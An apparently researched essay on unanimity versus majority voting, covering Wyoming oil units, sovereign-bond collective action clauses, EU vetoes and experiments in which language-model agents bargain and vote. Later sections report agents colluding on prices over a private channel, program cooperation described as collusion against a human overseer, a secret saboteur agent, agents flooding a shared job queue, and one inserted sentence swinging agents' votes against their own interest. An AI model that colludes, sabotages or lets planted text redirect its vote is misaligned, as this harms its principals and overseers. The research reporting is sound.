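Quimbee's case summary, *Gilmore v. Oil and Gas Conservation Commission*, describes a Wyoming oil unit whose owners negotiated late. Over three years they considered 71 formulas for dividing the oil and chose one with 11 parameters, which won 75.89 per cent approval. This fell short of the required 80 per cent, so the state commission used its power to lower the threshold to 75. Gilmore, an owner who received 1.2 per cent of the output, sued because the formula relied on a recent period in which his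 production had been interrupted. He also claimed that an old survey had cost him about 33 acres. A district court upheld the commission's decision, and he appealed. Agreement was slow even under a supermajority rule, but the rule kept a dispute over about one per cent of the oil from blocking the whole unit.

### Government bonds and collective action clauses

A government that cannot repay its bonds has no bankruptcy court to turn to. It has to ask its creditors to exchange their bonds for new ones that are worth less, and the loss they accept is called a haircut. Bonds issued under New York law used to require every holder to consent to any change in the payment terms. A creditor who refused could not stop others from exchanging their bonds, but could keep the old bond and sue for full payment.

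Suppose a government owes 100 creditors $1 million each and can afford to pay $60 million in total. If everyone accepts a reduced payment, each gets $600,000. If ten refuse and the government pays them in full, the other 90 get about $556,000 each. If 40 refuse, the other 60 get about $333,000 each. Each creditor would like to be among the few who refuse, and nobody wants to accept if many others refuse.

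A collective action clause lets a majority of bondholders change the payment terms for all of them. Buchheit and Gulati (2020), in *The Argentine collective action clause controversy*, trace the idea to English company bonds of 1879. Such clauses became common in government bonds under New York law only from 2003, according to the International Monetary Fund in *The International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt Involving Private-Sector Creditors* (2020). The newest kind lets the government choose among three voting methods.

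The table applies them to an invented government with three bonds worth 600, 300 and 100 million dollars. Holders of 90 per cent of the large bond, 80 per cent of the medium one and 40 per cent of the small one accept its offer.

| Method | Acceptances required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bond by bond | 75% of each bond | Binds all holders of the large and medium bonds, but not the small one |
| Two-limb | Two-thirds of all bonds together and half of each bond | Fails because of the small bond |
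| Single-limb | 75% of all bonds together | Passes with 82% and binds everyone |

The voting method determines how much it costs to become a holdout. If bonds trade at 40 cents on the dollar during a crisis, an investor can block a bond-by-bond vote on the small bond by buying just over a quarter of it for about 10 million dollars. Under the two-limb method, the investor would need to buy half of the small bond, for 20 million dollars. To block a single-limb vote, the investor would need more than a quarter of all the government's bonds, for about 100 million dollars.

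### What the clauses changed

Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch (2021), in *Restructuring Sovereign Bonds*, studied 418 bonds in 23 restructurings between 1994 and 2015. The final share of holdouts was 10 to 20 percentage points lower for bonds with collective action clauses than for those without. This estimate controls for the characteristics of each bond and compares bonds within the same restructuring, so differences between countries cannot explain it. The clauses made a significant difference when the haircut was about 30 per cent or more, but had almost no effect when it was small.

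Collective action clauses did not make creditors noticeably more willing to accept new bonds. Bonds with and without the clauses had similar shares of holdouts before the vote bound the minority. In the bargaining models, majority rule makes parties settle because those left out may get nothing. A bondholder who loses a vote normally receives the same new bond as the majority, so refusing carries no such risk. The clauses therefore reduce holdouts by binding the minority to the vote, rather than by making creditors afraid of being left out.

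Greece used two voting methods in its 2012 debt restructuring. More than half of its foreign-law bonds with bond-by-bond voting clauses failed to reach the required majority, and holders of 6.4 billion euros of debt stayed out. Shortly before the exchange, parliament passed an act that pooled the votes of 75 Greek-law bonds and let a two-thirds majority bind all their holders. All 75 were exchanged in full.

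The two groups differed in more than the voting method. A government can rewrite its own law but not another country's, so holders of foreign-law bonds had a better chance in court and more reason to refuse. Greece also introduced the pooled vote after investors had bought their bonds, when it was clear who would lose from it. Fang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the voting method by simulating different clauses in the restructurings of Greece, Argentina and Uruguay. In their simulations, only a single-limb vote secured full participation. The simulations show how votes add up under each clause, but investors might buy different bonds or vote differently if they knew that another method would apply.

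Sri Lanka's dispute with Hamilton Reserve Bank shows how a holdout can use a bond-by-bond clause. Hamilton holds slightly more than a quarter of a $1 billion bond that fell due in July 2022, just enough to block a 75 per cent vote. In June 2022 it sued in New York for full payment. In November 2023 the court suspended the case at the US government's request so that Sri Lanka could negotiate with its other creditors. Transnational Litigation Blog's *District Court Stays Debt Litigation Against Sri Lanka at U.S. Request* suggests that this may have been the first suspension of its kind and that such suspensions could become a powerful tool against holdouts.

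According to the newspaper Daily FT, more than 95 per cent of the other bondholders had joined Sri Lanka's exchange by December 2024. Hamilton, which had refused to join, continued its lawsuit. Fernando (2026) reports in *SL-HRB litigation* that in March 2026 the judge allowed Sri Lanka to submit more expert evidence for its argument that Hamilton is not the true owner of the bonds. Hamilton's refusal had not prevented the deal, but it had led to almost four years of litigation.

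The IMF found that restructurings completed between 2014 and 2020 took 1.2 years on average, compared with 3.5 years between 1978 and 2010. It credits the clauses for much of the improvement and reports no later lawsuits by private creditors where governments used them. But more governments also negotiated before defaulting in the later period. Such talks were already faster in the earlier period, when they took one year on average, compared with five years for talks after a default.

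Five of the nine countries in the later group restructured before defaulting. With this mix, the average would have been about 2.8 years if talks before and after default had each taken as long as they did in the earlier group. The shift toward restructuring before default can therefore explain roughly 0.7 of the 2.3 years saved. The clauses may account for much of the rest, though the IMF's comparison does not separate their effect from that of other changes.

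Ukraine restructured debts with and without collective action clauses at almost the same time. In 2015, a vote under these clauses brought all holders of its international bonds, worth 18 billion dollars, into the exchange. A few months later, only 80 per cent of lenders by value took part in a restructuring of half a billion dollars of commercial loans that lacked the clauses. Loan contracts often lack majority rules for payment terms, so governments that borrow mainly from banks benefit less from the improved clauses in bonds.

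### Protecting creditors who lose the vote

The single-limb method protects the minority by requiring the government to make every bondholder in the pool the same offer, or let them all choose from the same menu. The majority therefore cannot vote itself better terms. This requirement resembles the uniform road repairs that Downs proposed in his reply to Tullock. It can be costly for the government, because an offer good enough for the most demanding bondholders must go to everybody.

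Argentina and Ecuador became the first countries to use the new clauses in August 2020, and both chose the two-limb method. The single-limb method requires a uniform offer and a higher overall majority, which helps to explain their choice. *The Aggregation Dilemma* shows that a single-limb vote is useful when a small bond has holders who are especially hard to satisfy. If the bonds are similar, or the difficult one is large, a government can meet the two-limb thresholds and avoid both requirements.

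Ecuador and Argentina both reached agreement within nine months of starting. In Ecuador, creditors holding 98.3 per cent of the debt by value accepted, and collective action clauses bound the rest. Argentina restructured more than 65 billion dollars of foreign-law bonds and reached 99 per cent participation, although two of its bonds missed the threshold. Even with the clauses, Argentina needed long negotiations because three committees represented its creditors, each with its own views on the terms.

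Creditors in both countries objected to a tactic called re-designation, in which the government decides after the vote which bonds belong in the pool. In the example with three bonds, the government could drop the small bond and declare that 87 per cent of the remaining holders had accepted. Holders who had voted yes believing that all three bonds would share the loss would then find that the small bond had been spared. Argentina also reserved the right to use a "Pac-Man" strategy, which would absorb the remaining holdouts through later offers. IFR's *Americas Restructuring* describes both tactics as loopholes that could have let Argentina push its plan through piece by piece without broad support.

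The new bonds limit these tactics. A government may change the pool only if it gives bondholders five business days to withdraw their votes, or if more than two-thirds of the original pool accepted the offer. In the example, the government could still drop the small bond because 82 per cent of the original pool had accepted. A government that had won only 55 per cent would have to let creditors reconsider before it could switch to a smaller pool in which it had a majority.

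Some creditors sued Ecuador to stop the vote. A federal judge in New York refused to block it and upheld the country's use of collective action clauses, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *S.D.N.Y. Denies Securities Fraud TRO And Upholds Ecuador's Use Of Collective Action* (2020).

Bond prices suggest that investors value majority rule differently before and during a crisis. The IMF cites research showing that investors generally accept a lower interest rate on bonds with the newest voting clauses, especially from riskier governments. They seem to prefer an orderly restructuring when they do not know who might become a holdout. But once Ecuador was in trouble, its only bond with an older, more demanding clause traded at a higher price than the others. When a haircut is coming, a bond is worth more if its holders can more easily block the restructuring. Argentina's older bonds also sold for more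 than its newer ones, but some of the older bonds paid higher interest, so the voting rule may explain only part of the difference.

### Vetoes in the European Union and in treaty talks

Courts could make outvoted oil firms and bondholders accept the result. States are harder to compel, and many of their organizations still require everyone's consent for some or all decisions. The European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, complained in January 2019 that requiring unanimity among member governments had for years blocked important proposals on growth, competitiveness and fair taxation. As Miettinen and Vanberg note, the Commission presidents Jean-Claude Juncker and Ursula von der Leyen both proposed that the Council, where member states' ministers vote, use qualified majority voting more often. Support for the idea seems to have grown with the number of members, which fits Miettinen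 and Vanberg's prediction that vetoes cause more delay in larger groups.

A state may veto a common tax rule because the rule would leave it worse off, or because it is holding out for a larger share of the gains. The Commission would see a blocked proposal in either case, so that alone does not show that unanimity is inefficient.

Comparing how long EU laws take under majority and unanimity rules can be misleading, because the EU has kept unanimity for sensitive matters such as foreign policy, where decisions might be slow under any rule. Comparing the same subject before and after a change of rule is more informative, but treaties that extended majority voting also gave the European Parliament more power, which can slow legislation.

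Majority voting could have affected outcomes in the Council even if the rate of consensus was high, because a minister who expects to lose a vote may settle for a small concession and then vote yes. Similarly, about half of the units in the Oklahoma sample had everyone's approval, even though the state could have imposed many of them on a minority.

In treaty talks and other international bodies, requiring consent can delay an agreement or weaken it. The members of the World Trade Organization had set a deadline of December 2002 for deciding how to help countries that could not manufacture their own medicines. A single member prevented consensus, and the group did not reach a decision until August 2003. In the United Nations climate talks, states have failed to agree on comprehensive and binding limits on carbon dioxide emissions and have adopted less binding agreements instead. Measuring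 only the time to agreement would miss the weakness of such deals, just as counting Texas oil units would miss the waste along their boundaries.

A veto can also help a state obtain something unrelated to the decision. In 2022, before Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, publicly objected to their membership. Miettinen and Vanberg cite observers who saw this as an attempt to win concessions from the United States and other members, and they consider it consistent with the commitment tactics in their model. Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. Because NATO admits members only by unanimous consent, the case shows how a veto can delay a decision but not whether Turkey would have accepted a majority decision it opposed.

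## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model can negotiate for a party when a program shows it the possible deals, asks it for an offer or a vote, and carries out the result. Researchers can then run the same dispute under different decision rules and see what each agent asked for before the vote, which a tally of votes would not show.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) compared majority rule with unanimity in three-agent games. Each agent represented a group and had instructions to get the best payoff for it. One agent, the agenda setter, chose a single final offer from a menu of plans, and all three then voted. If the offer failed, each group received its fallback payoff. Under majority rule, two agents could pass a plan that left the third group with less than its fallback payoff, so these games allowed expropriation as well as exclusion.

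OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played all three roles in 18 games with eight plans each. The groups' interests coincided in six games and conflicted in 12. Each conflict game had exactly one plan that left every group better off than its fallback. The agenda setter made an opening offer, the other two agents answered with counteroffers, and the agenda setter then made the final offer. Ali ran this last stage twice for each game and rule, once showing the agents only which plans the others had named and once also showing them the accompanying messages. This gave 24 final votes on conflict games under each rule.

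Under majority rule, the agents passed 15 of the 24 offers, each of which left one group below its fallback payoff. Under unanimity, they passed two, both good for all three groups, and the other 22 votes ended with the fallback. When interests coincided, the agents passed the best plan every time under both rules. Over all 18 games, the worst-off group averaged about 5 points more under unanimity, on a scale from 0 to 100.

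The veto could protect the losers even if the agents behaved no differently. Ali re-examined the votes cast under majority rule and found that requiring three votes would have blocked all 15 harmful deals. It is harder to explain why the agents found so few good deals under unanimity, since every conflict game contained a good deal.

### The plan that never reached a vote

Ali looked for the cause in 60 simpler games, which Alibaba's model Qwen3-Next-80B played under unanimity. Each game had four plans. One was the fallback, one gave the agenda setter's group the most but harmed another group, and two were compromises that benefited everyone. Before the offer, the agent whose group stood to lose could publicly name the plan it wanted. The table shows the payoffs in one game.

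| Plan | Agenda setter's group | Threatened group | Third group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise that the threatened agent requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Plan that the agenda setter offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

The offer would have left the threatened group 9 points worse off, so its agent voted no and everyone got the fallback. The agenda setter's group received 41 points, although the other compromise would have given it 57.

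In all 60 games, the threatened agent asked for a plan that would have helped everyone. It refused a loss after making this request, so someone who saw only the votes might mistake it for a holdout.

Ali ran two copies of the agenda setter in each game. Both saw the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain under each plan. With this count, 31 of the 60 games ended in a deal that was good for everyone, compared with 6 without it. In 26 games only the copy with the count succeeded, and in one game only the copy without it did.

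The voters, who never saw the count, approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the threatened agent rejected all 83 that would have harmed its group. The agreements failed because of what the agenda setter chose to offer.

In the Baron-Ferejohn model, a proposer always does better with an offer that passes. Theories of holdouts explain delay by commitments and bluffs, but the agents in these games could not bind themselves, and the agenda setter could see every group's payoffs, which were enough to work out which plans would pass. In 54 of the 60 games without the count, it still made an offer that failed.

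Even with the count, the agenda setter did little better than chance. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a random choice would have succeeded in 30 games on average. The agenda setter also did not reliably pick the compromise that gave its own group more, choosing it 14 times and the threatened agent's request 17 times. Ali points out that an agenda setter could succeed by choosing any plan marked with a three, so the result does not show that the model had learned to predict votes.

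Putting the threatened agent's request straight to a vote might help more than a better display, because every game would then have had a plan on the ballot that benefited everyone. Ali did not test this procedure, which resembles Baron and Ferejohn's open rule.

The GPT-4.1 games failed for a somewhat different reason. In the conflict games under unanimity, the agents rarely proposed the good plan, even though all of them could have accepted it. The agenda setter put it to a vote in two of 24 final offers, compared with an average of three if it had chosen at random among eight plans. The other two agents named it in none of their 24 counteroffers.

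Ali later gave GPT-4.1 the records of those 12 negotiations and asked for new final offers. With the standard instructions, the model proposed the good plan once. When Ali showed it how many groups would gain and told it to assume that voters accept gains and refuse losses, it did so nine times. This test had no votes, but it suggests that the agents failed to agree under unanimity largely because they did not work out what would pass.

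### Harmful deals can still raise the total

The agenda setter's plan in the example has the highest total in the table. If each agent had voted for its own group's interest, the plan would have passed under majority rule, raising the total from 125 to 181 but leaving one group 9 points worse off. The 15 harmful deals in the GPT-4.1 games therefore show that majorities took value from a party, but not that they wasted any.

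If the agenda setter's group could have transferred 10 points to the threatened group, all three groups would have gained, ending up with 67, 43 and 71 points. Buchanan and Tullock's defence of unanimity relies on such transfers. Ali's agents could only choose from the menu, so unanimity blocked a plan that compensation might have saved.

The comparison of the two rules rests on only 12 three-party conflict games. One model played every role, so a shared weakness may have led the agents to overlook the same plan. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may find an offer that can pass without help.

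Allowing only one final offer probably made unanimity look worse, because an agenda setter whose offer failed could not try again, and a second round might have corrected many of the mistakes. Under unanimity, the students in Miller and Vanberg's experiment agreed much more often than GPT-4.1, but the students could divide the money however they liked and always had an equal split available. The gap is therefore weak evidence of whether people or models bargain better.

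### Vetoes based on faulty evidence

A party that is wrong about the facts may also veto a good proposal. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) simulated this problem for organizations that apply the same published rule, such as a limit on the voltage a transistor may carry in a spacecraft. Each organization has private test results that show where the rule is wrong, and can propose an edit. The simulation used invented data, and each party's vote depended on its private records. It therefore tests voting rules rather than the behaviour of language models.

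With three parties and majority rule, an edit that harmed only one party passed because the other two voted for it. Parties that wanted opposite corrections could also take turns winning, so the shared rule kept changing and its content depended on the most recent vote.

Under unanimity, a party with faulty records vetoed the correct edit in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases. It objected because its records made the edit look harmful, not to gain a larger share, so it needed better evidence. A majority could have overruled it, but majority rule also let harmful edits pass.

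Unanimity did not always prevent harm either, because parties can veto only the harm they recognize. When two parties' evidence conflicted, the only new limit that all three would accept fell in a range where one of them had no test results. The limit passed unanimously and broke as many cases as it fixed.

Votes also revealed private information. One party made nine proposals, watched how another party voted on them, and estimated that party's private limit at 37, when it was actually 38. In a negotiation, the same method could reveal the lowest offer a party would accept.

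O'Hare also tried a rule under which a veto stood only if a test house confirmed it by remeasuring the disputed cases. This resolved the conflicts, but the simulated test house was always right, so the rule could hardly fail. O'Hare's final design replaces votes with a neutral body that checks each edit against a set of test cases that no party chose, though O'Hare knows of no field that has such a set yet.

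### Agents that accept too little or refuse too much

A veto protects an agent only if the agent uses it to block harmful offers. In Ali's games, each voter saw what the offer and the fallback would pay its group, and the threatened agent in the Qwen games never accepted a loss. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder task. Five agents negotiated five issues in a project, such as budget and location, with four options for each issue. Each agent had private scores for the options and a minimum total that a deal had to reach, so to judge an offer it had to add up five scores and compare the sum with its minimum.

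A deal needed four of the five votes, but one agent was a saboteur secretly trying to make the talks fail. Under unanimity, the saboteur could have blocked every deal. The four-vote rule let the other agents pass a deal without it, but only if all four agreed, so each of them had a veto in practice whenever the saboteur voted no.

Of the 1,024 possible deals, eight to ten met every honest agent's minimum. The agents had up to 15 rounds to find one. The table gives results for 200 games with each model in the basic version of the experiment. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

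| Model | Games with a deal | Deals in which an agent accepted less than its minimum | Games with a deal free of this mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47% | 0% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36% |
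| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32% |

GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning reached the most deals, but it ranks last when deals in which an agent mistakenly accepted too little are excluded. Raising the threshold to five votes would not have protected those agents, because they had voted yes.

Even a small error rate can be dangerous when offers keep coming. Suppose an agent has a veto, everyone else wants a deal that would harm it, and it mistakenly accepts such an offer one time in ten. In 15 rounds the other four agents can make 12 offers, so the chance that it accepts at least one is 72 per cent. Mistaken acceptance is the more serious error because it makes the deal final, while a mistaken rejection usually leads to another round. Where scores are simple numbers, a short program could prevent mistaken acceptances by adding up the scores and blocking a yes vote on any offer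 below the agent's minimum.

The reasoning versions of Gemini and Grok made the opposite mistake. They never accepted too little but reached a deal in fewer than half of their games. Two of the four honest agents had instructions to bargain hard and to concede only after seeing evidence that the others were unlikely to offer more. In these two roles, Gemini rejected 72 per cent of acceptable offers and Grok rejected 81 per cent.

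In other versions of the experiment, agents kept trust scores for one another from game to game, but many talks still came close to a deal and failed. In about 90 per cent of the failed Gemini games and up to 48 per cent of the failed Grok games, an honest agent made an offer that met every honest agent's minimum, but one hard bargainer and the saboteur voted against it.

The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but only 0.8 per cent of these cases included private reasoning in which it recognized that the saboteur's refusal made its own vote decisive. Like Ali's agenda setters, these agents had the information they needed but did not work out how the vote would turn out.

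Advice on how to use the trust scores helped some agents. In a second set of games with only one hard bargainer, Grok agents reached a deal 45.5 per cent of the time without trust scores and up to 68.5 per cent with scores and advice. Scores without advice made no significant difference. Gemini agents identified the saboteur more accurately on average but gained less from the advice.

Sarker and colleagues did not compare the four-vote rule with any other. The hard bargainers also held out partly because they were instructed to, so the results do not show how often agents would hold out on their own.

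### A group that would not expel its members

The majorities in Ali's games often made one group worse off, but agents that can harm a minority do not always do so. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents managed a fishery. Each agent needed seven fish per round, and the fish left in the lake doubled after each catch, up to the lake's capacity. In the harshest setting, the capacity fell to 56, so the group could take only 28 fish per round without depleting the lake, enough for four agents. An agent that could not cover a shortfall from its savings had to drop out permanently.

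The agents could write laws as short computer programs, for example to limit catches or expel a member. Voters saw a test run of what each law would do, and a law took effect if a majority voted for it. Rehm ran the game with eight models and three levels of scarcity.

In test runs, 17 per cent of all proposed laws identified a member to expel, but the agents passed only 1.6 per cent of these laws, compared with 35 per cent of proposed catch limits. Even in the harshest setting, where the lake could not feed everyone, they passed only 3.4 per cent of laws to expel someone. Only one of the 40 groups in that setting lasted all 12 rounds without starvation.

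Self-interest explains only part of this. In the harshest setting, agents voted for a law that would expel them 6 per cent of the time, and agents that the law would spare voted for it only 18 per cent of the time. Kim and Lim's students, by contrast, usually put nearly all of the loss on one or two members.

The proposals may have been part of the problem. Of the 118 proposed laws in this setting to expel specific members, 91 would have removed at least two of the five, often including the member who proposed the law. Ali's agents also had explicit instructions to get the most for their own group, and they saw exactly what the group would get from each offer.

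The agents' reluctance depended on how a law appeared on the ballot. Rehm varied when one law's expulsion would take effect. Voters approved the law 8 per cent of the time when the test run named a member who would leave at once, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the test run showed nobody leaving. Most voters understood the delayed version, since two-thirds of those who read a one-sentence summary mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote. A minority that relies on the majority's reluctance could lose this protection if a law's wording or timing changed.

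Rehm did not test unanimity, which would have given every member a veto over its own expulsion. The only group that survived the harshest setting in the main experiment had passed a law expelling four members, including the law's author. Three of those four voted for it. With the same votes, the law would have failed under unanimity and the group would probably have collapsed. But agents that knew everyone had to agree might have written different laws, such as rules for sharing the catch.

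Rehm tried letting one agent pass laws alone. Six of 40 groups then survived the harshest setting, compared with one under majority rule, but the difference may be due to chance. A common fund helped more, with 11 of 40 groups surviving when they started with 100 units in the treasury. Ten of those 11 kept all five members, because the fund let agents cover the shortage instead of deciding who had to leave. Eleven groups also survived when agents had more time to reason, but all of them did so by reducing their membership.

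In a separate test, Rehm asked agents to vote on their own expulsion under the harshest conditions. They approved it 34 per cent of the time with no extra instruction, 91 per cent after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent after a sentence about self-interest. An agent that represents a client could therefore vote against the client's interest, despite having a veto, if another party managed to slip a sentence about duty into its instructions.

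### Committees that look for the right answer

Agents also vote when they share a goal, such as solving a problem or judging a request. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) had agents discuss test questions and choose an answer by consensus, by vote or by letting one agent judge. Consensus did better on questions that required knowledge, while votes and judges did better on logic problems. The agents used Llama 3, an early model by current standards.

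*SoK* (2026), a study of infrastructure for economies of AI agents, tested unanimity and majority rule in committees drawn from eight models. Every committee judged the same 120 requests. Individual models gave 19 to 67 approvals that the study counted as below its reference level. For committees of seven under majority rule, the range narrowed to 42 to 50 but the median hardly changed, so larger committees were more consistent but no better on average. Under unanimity, a single missing vote left a request undecided.

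These results do not settle which rule is better for bargaining. When agents share a goal, a majority that overrules a mistaken member helps that member too, and nobody gains by rejecting the right answer. In a negotiation, the outvoted party may be right that the deal will harm it and still bear the loss. A committee that only has to find the right answer also has no surplus to divide, so its members have no reason to hold out for a larger share or to leave anyone out.

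## Features of AI agents that bear on the choice of rule

Ali's agents could not bind themselves to a demand, and a program carried out whatever they voted for. Outside an experiment, agents may be able to make binding demands, read each other's code or sabotage a decision they oppose. Most research on these abilities is theoretical or involves only two agents, so its implications for decision rules must be partly inferred from the bargaining models.

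### Commitments in instructions and in code

A short program can stop an agent from accepting less than its fallback payoff by mistake. The agent's owner can also raise the minimum it will accept to, say, 40 per cent of the surplus, which is much easier than rallying public opinion behind a demand. The higher minimum works as a commitment like those in Miettinen and Vanberg's model, provided that the other parties can see it and believe the owner won't change it.

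*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) predicts that the assistants that commit fastest and most firmly will serve their owners best, possibly leaving other people worse off. In the bargaining models, this prediction holds when everyone must consent. Under any other rule, a proposer could leave such an assistant out and win the vote of a party that demands less.

Instructions in a prompt probably bind an agent less reliably than code does. In Rehm's test, one added sentence changed how most agents voted on their own expulsion. If prompted demands sometimes hold and sometimes fail, they fall in the middle range where ten parties with vetoes lose most of the surplus. Limits written in code might hold almost every time, which would allow agreement without delay. None of these studies tested this with AI agents.

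The model also assumes that commitments fail independently, which may be wrong for copies of one system. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents building a game chose the same name for their branch of the code. If all commitments held or failed together, no party could profit from another's failure, so the temptation to demand more would disappear.

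The case for requiring all but one vote depends on parties undercutting each other for a place in the deal, so it may be weaker when the agents are similar. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and they still matched prices to the penny without one. Agents that bargain with each other repeatedly might likewise avoid undercutting, and letting a deal pass without one party's vote would then do less to prevent delay.

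### Commitments that depend on other agents

A commitment can also help parties settle. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitments that one agent can make alone from those that need several agents' consent, and conditional commitments from unconditional ones. Some American states, for example, have promised their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only if enough other states do the same.

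Programs that read each other's code can make conditional promises without a court to enforce them. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that cooperates only if the other player's code is identical to its own. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different one, because the other player's program would then defect.

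Exact matching is unreliable because two programs that behave alike may differ in a single line. A more robust program cooperates if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each copy's decision depends on a proof about the other. Language models can already handle some of this reasoning. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85 per cent on a test of reasoning about such programs, and agents wrote code that adapted to an opponent's code.

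In a negotiation, every party could submit a program that accepts an equal split if all the other programs do. But two parties could also submit programs that each demand 60 per cent. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes programs that renegotiate. If incompatible demands would leave both parties with 10 out of 100, and both programs contain a suitable renegotiation clause, they switch to a division that gives each party more than 10. Because a better outcome after a clash could encourage tough demands, the clause would have to avoid rewarding them.

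*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a mechanism in which agents propose a joint plan that binds them only if all of them commit to it. If one declines, everyone is free to act as they like. This prevents an agent from being bound alone, but it is a unanimity rule, so an agent can still refuse to commit in the hope of a better plan.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because it can both build trust and create new risks. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that programs able to simulate each other can make new kinds of threat, and that language-model agents in such games have behaved both deceptively and cooperatively.

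Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose as programs learned more about each other, but in their setting cooperation represents collusion against a human overseer. Such knowledge could also help some agents form a bloc within a negotiating group. Two agents that can verify each other's code could commit to voting together, and two votes are enough to block a deal under the all-but-one rule. A majority could commit to sharing every later deal only among its members. They would then have less reason to settle too early, but everyone else would be permanently excluded.

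### Rounds that last seconds

If delay costs 10 per cent a year, three towns sharing 12 million dollars lose about 40 cents in total when a ten-second round of bargaining fails. An agent can afford to refuse thousands of offers, so the total loss depends on how long the dispute lasts.

Shorter rounds do not necessarily shorten a dispute. Suppose three parties with vetoes in Miettinen and Vanberg's model have all committed to moderately aggressive demands, so that a deal is possible only if at least one commitment fails. If each commitment fails once a year on average, the parties wait about four months and lose about 3 per cent of the surplus, whether a round lasts a second or an hour. If each failed once an hour on average, they would wait about 20 minutes. How often owners let their agents reconsider may therefore matter more than how fast the agents exchange offers.

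Very short rounds also allow an equilibrium without delay if parties can renew broken commitments immediately, which software can do easily. But the model does not guarantee that agents would reach this equilibrium.

Models of obstinate parties support the same conclusion. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021) explains that bargaining with ever shorter rounds approaches a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. Miettinen and Vanberg note that delay persists in this limit as long as a party might really be obstinate. These models have two parties, who always need each other's consent. Offers on eBay travel almost instantly, yet only about a third of bargaining threads there ended in immediate agreement, according to data cited in *Reputational Spillovers* (2026).

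AI agents bargain quickly, so a failed offer almost always leads to another, which probably makes the typical fault of each rule worse. In Piazolo and Vanberg's model, a greater chance of another offer gives parties more reason to bluff under unanimity rule, where each has a veto, and more reason to accept almost nothing under majority rule, where they have none.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that automated licence negotiations may never settle on a price, even when a deal would benefit both sides. Agents pursue their objectives exactly as written, in many negotiations at once, and a deadlock can develop before people notice. This is a prediction, but agents have jammed a shared system before. When Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues with limited capacity, the agents checked for openings up to 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million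 requests to get 117 jobs accepted. A negotiation without a limit on proposals could jam in the same way.

A deadline would end the deadlock but strengthen whoever makes the last offer. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents bargained over a price. When both agents knew what the good was worth to each of them and one made a single offer, sellers played by GPT-5.1 took 97.3 per cent of the gains from trade if they made the offer and 0.4 per cent if the buyer did. With six messages, the figures were 74.5 and 32.6 per cent.

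### Verifying fallback payoffs

In Piazolo and Vanberg's example, a party with a fallback payoff of 10 can pretend to have 40, and unanimity wastes 11.25 of the 100 on average. If A could check the fallback payoffs of B and C, it would offer each exactly that amount, so the talks would never break down and nothing would be wasted. A's expected payoff would rise from 27.5 to 50, while the combined expected payoff of B and C would fall from 61.25 to 50.

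Even so, they may not be able to keep their secret. A party with a fallback payoff of 40 loses nothing by proving it, so A can assume that anyone who offers no proof has only 10. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, explain that the option of giving proof is often enough to get parties to reveal their private information, but not when the proof would also reveal something else. In their example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is. It refuses because the inspectors would also discover where it is vulnerable to a sneak attack, and the war happens.

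DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that disclose information only to parties whose programs will also disclose information and follow an agreed plan. A country could then admit inspectors from a rival whose program rules out a sneak attack. They prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others punished it. These outcomes include efficient ones, but they divide the surplus in many ways, so the parties could still disagree about which to choose.

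Neither current AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for others to verify their commitments by inspecting them. An agent would have to prove that the code it shows is the code that runs, and showing the code might reveal the agent's private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed computer, which would erase everything if a copy tried to send out information that another agent had refused to disclose. Systems from different developers might still be unable to understand each other's commitments. Even perfect inspection would reveal only what an owner had told its agent, so an owner could hide an outside offer by not telling the agent about it.

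Under majority rule, having a verified fallback payoff would not secure a party a place in the deal, but that payoff could be used to set a guaranteed minimum.

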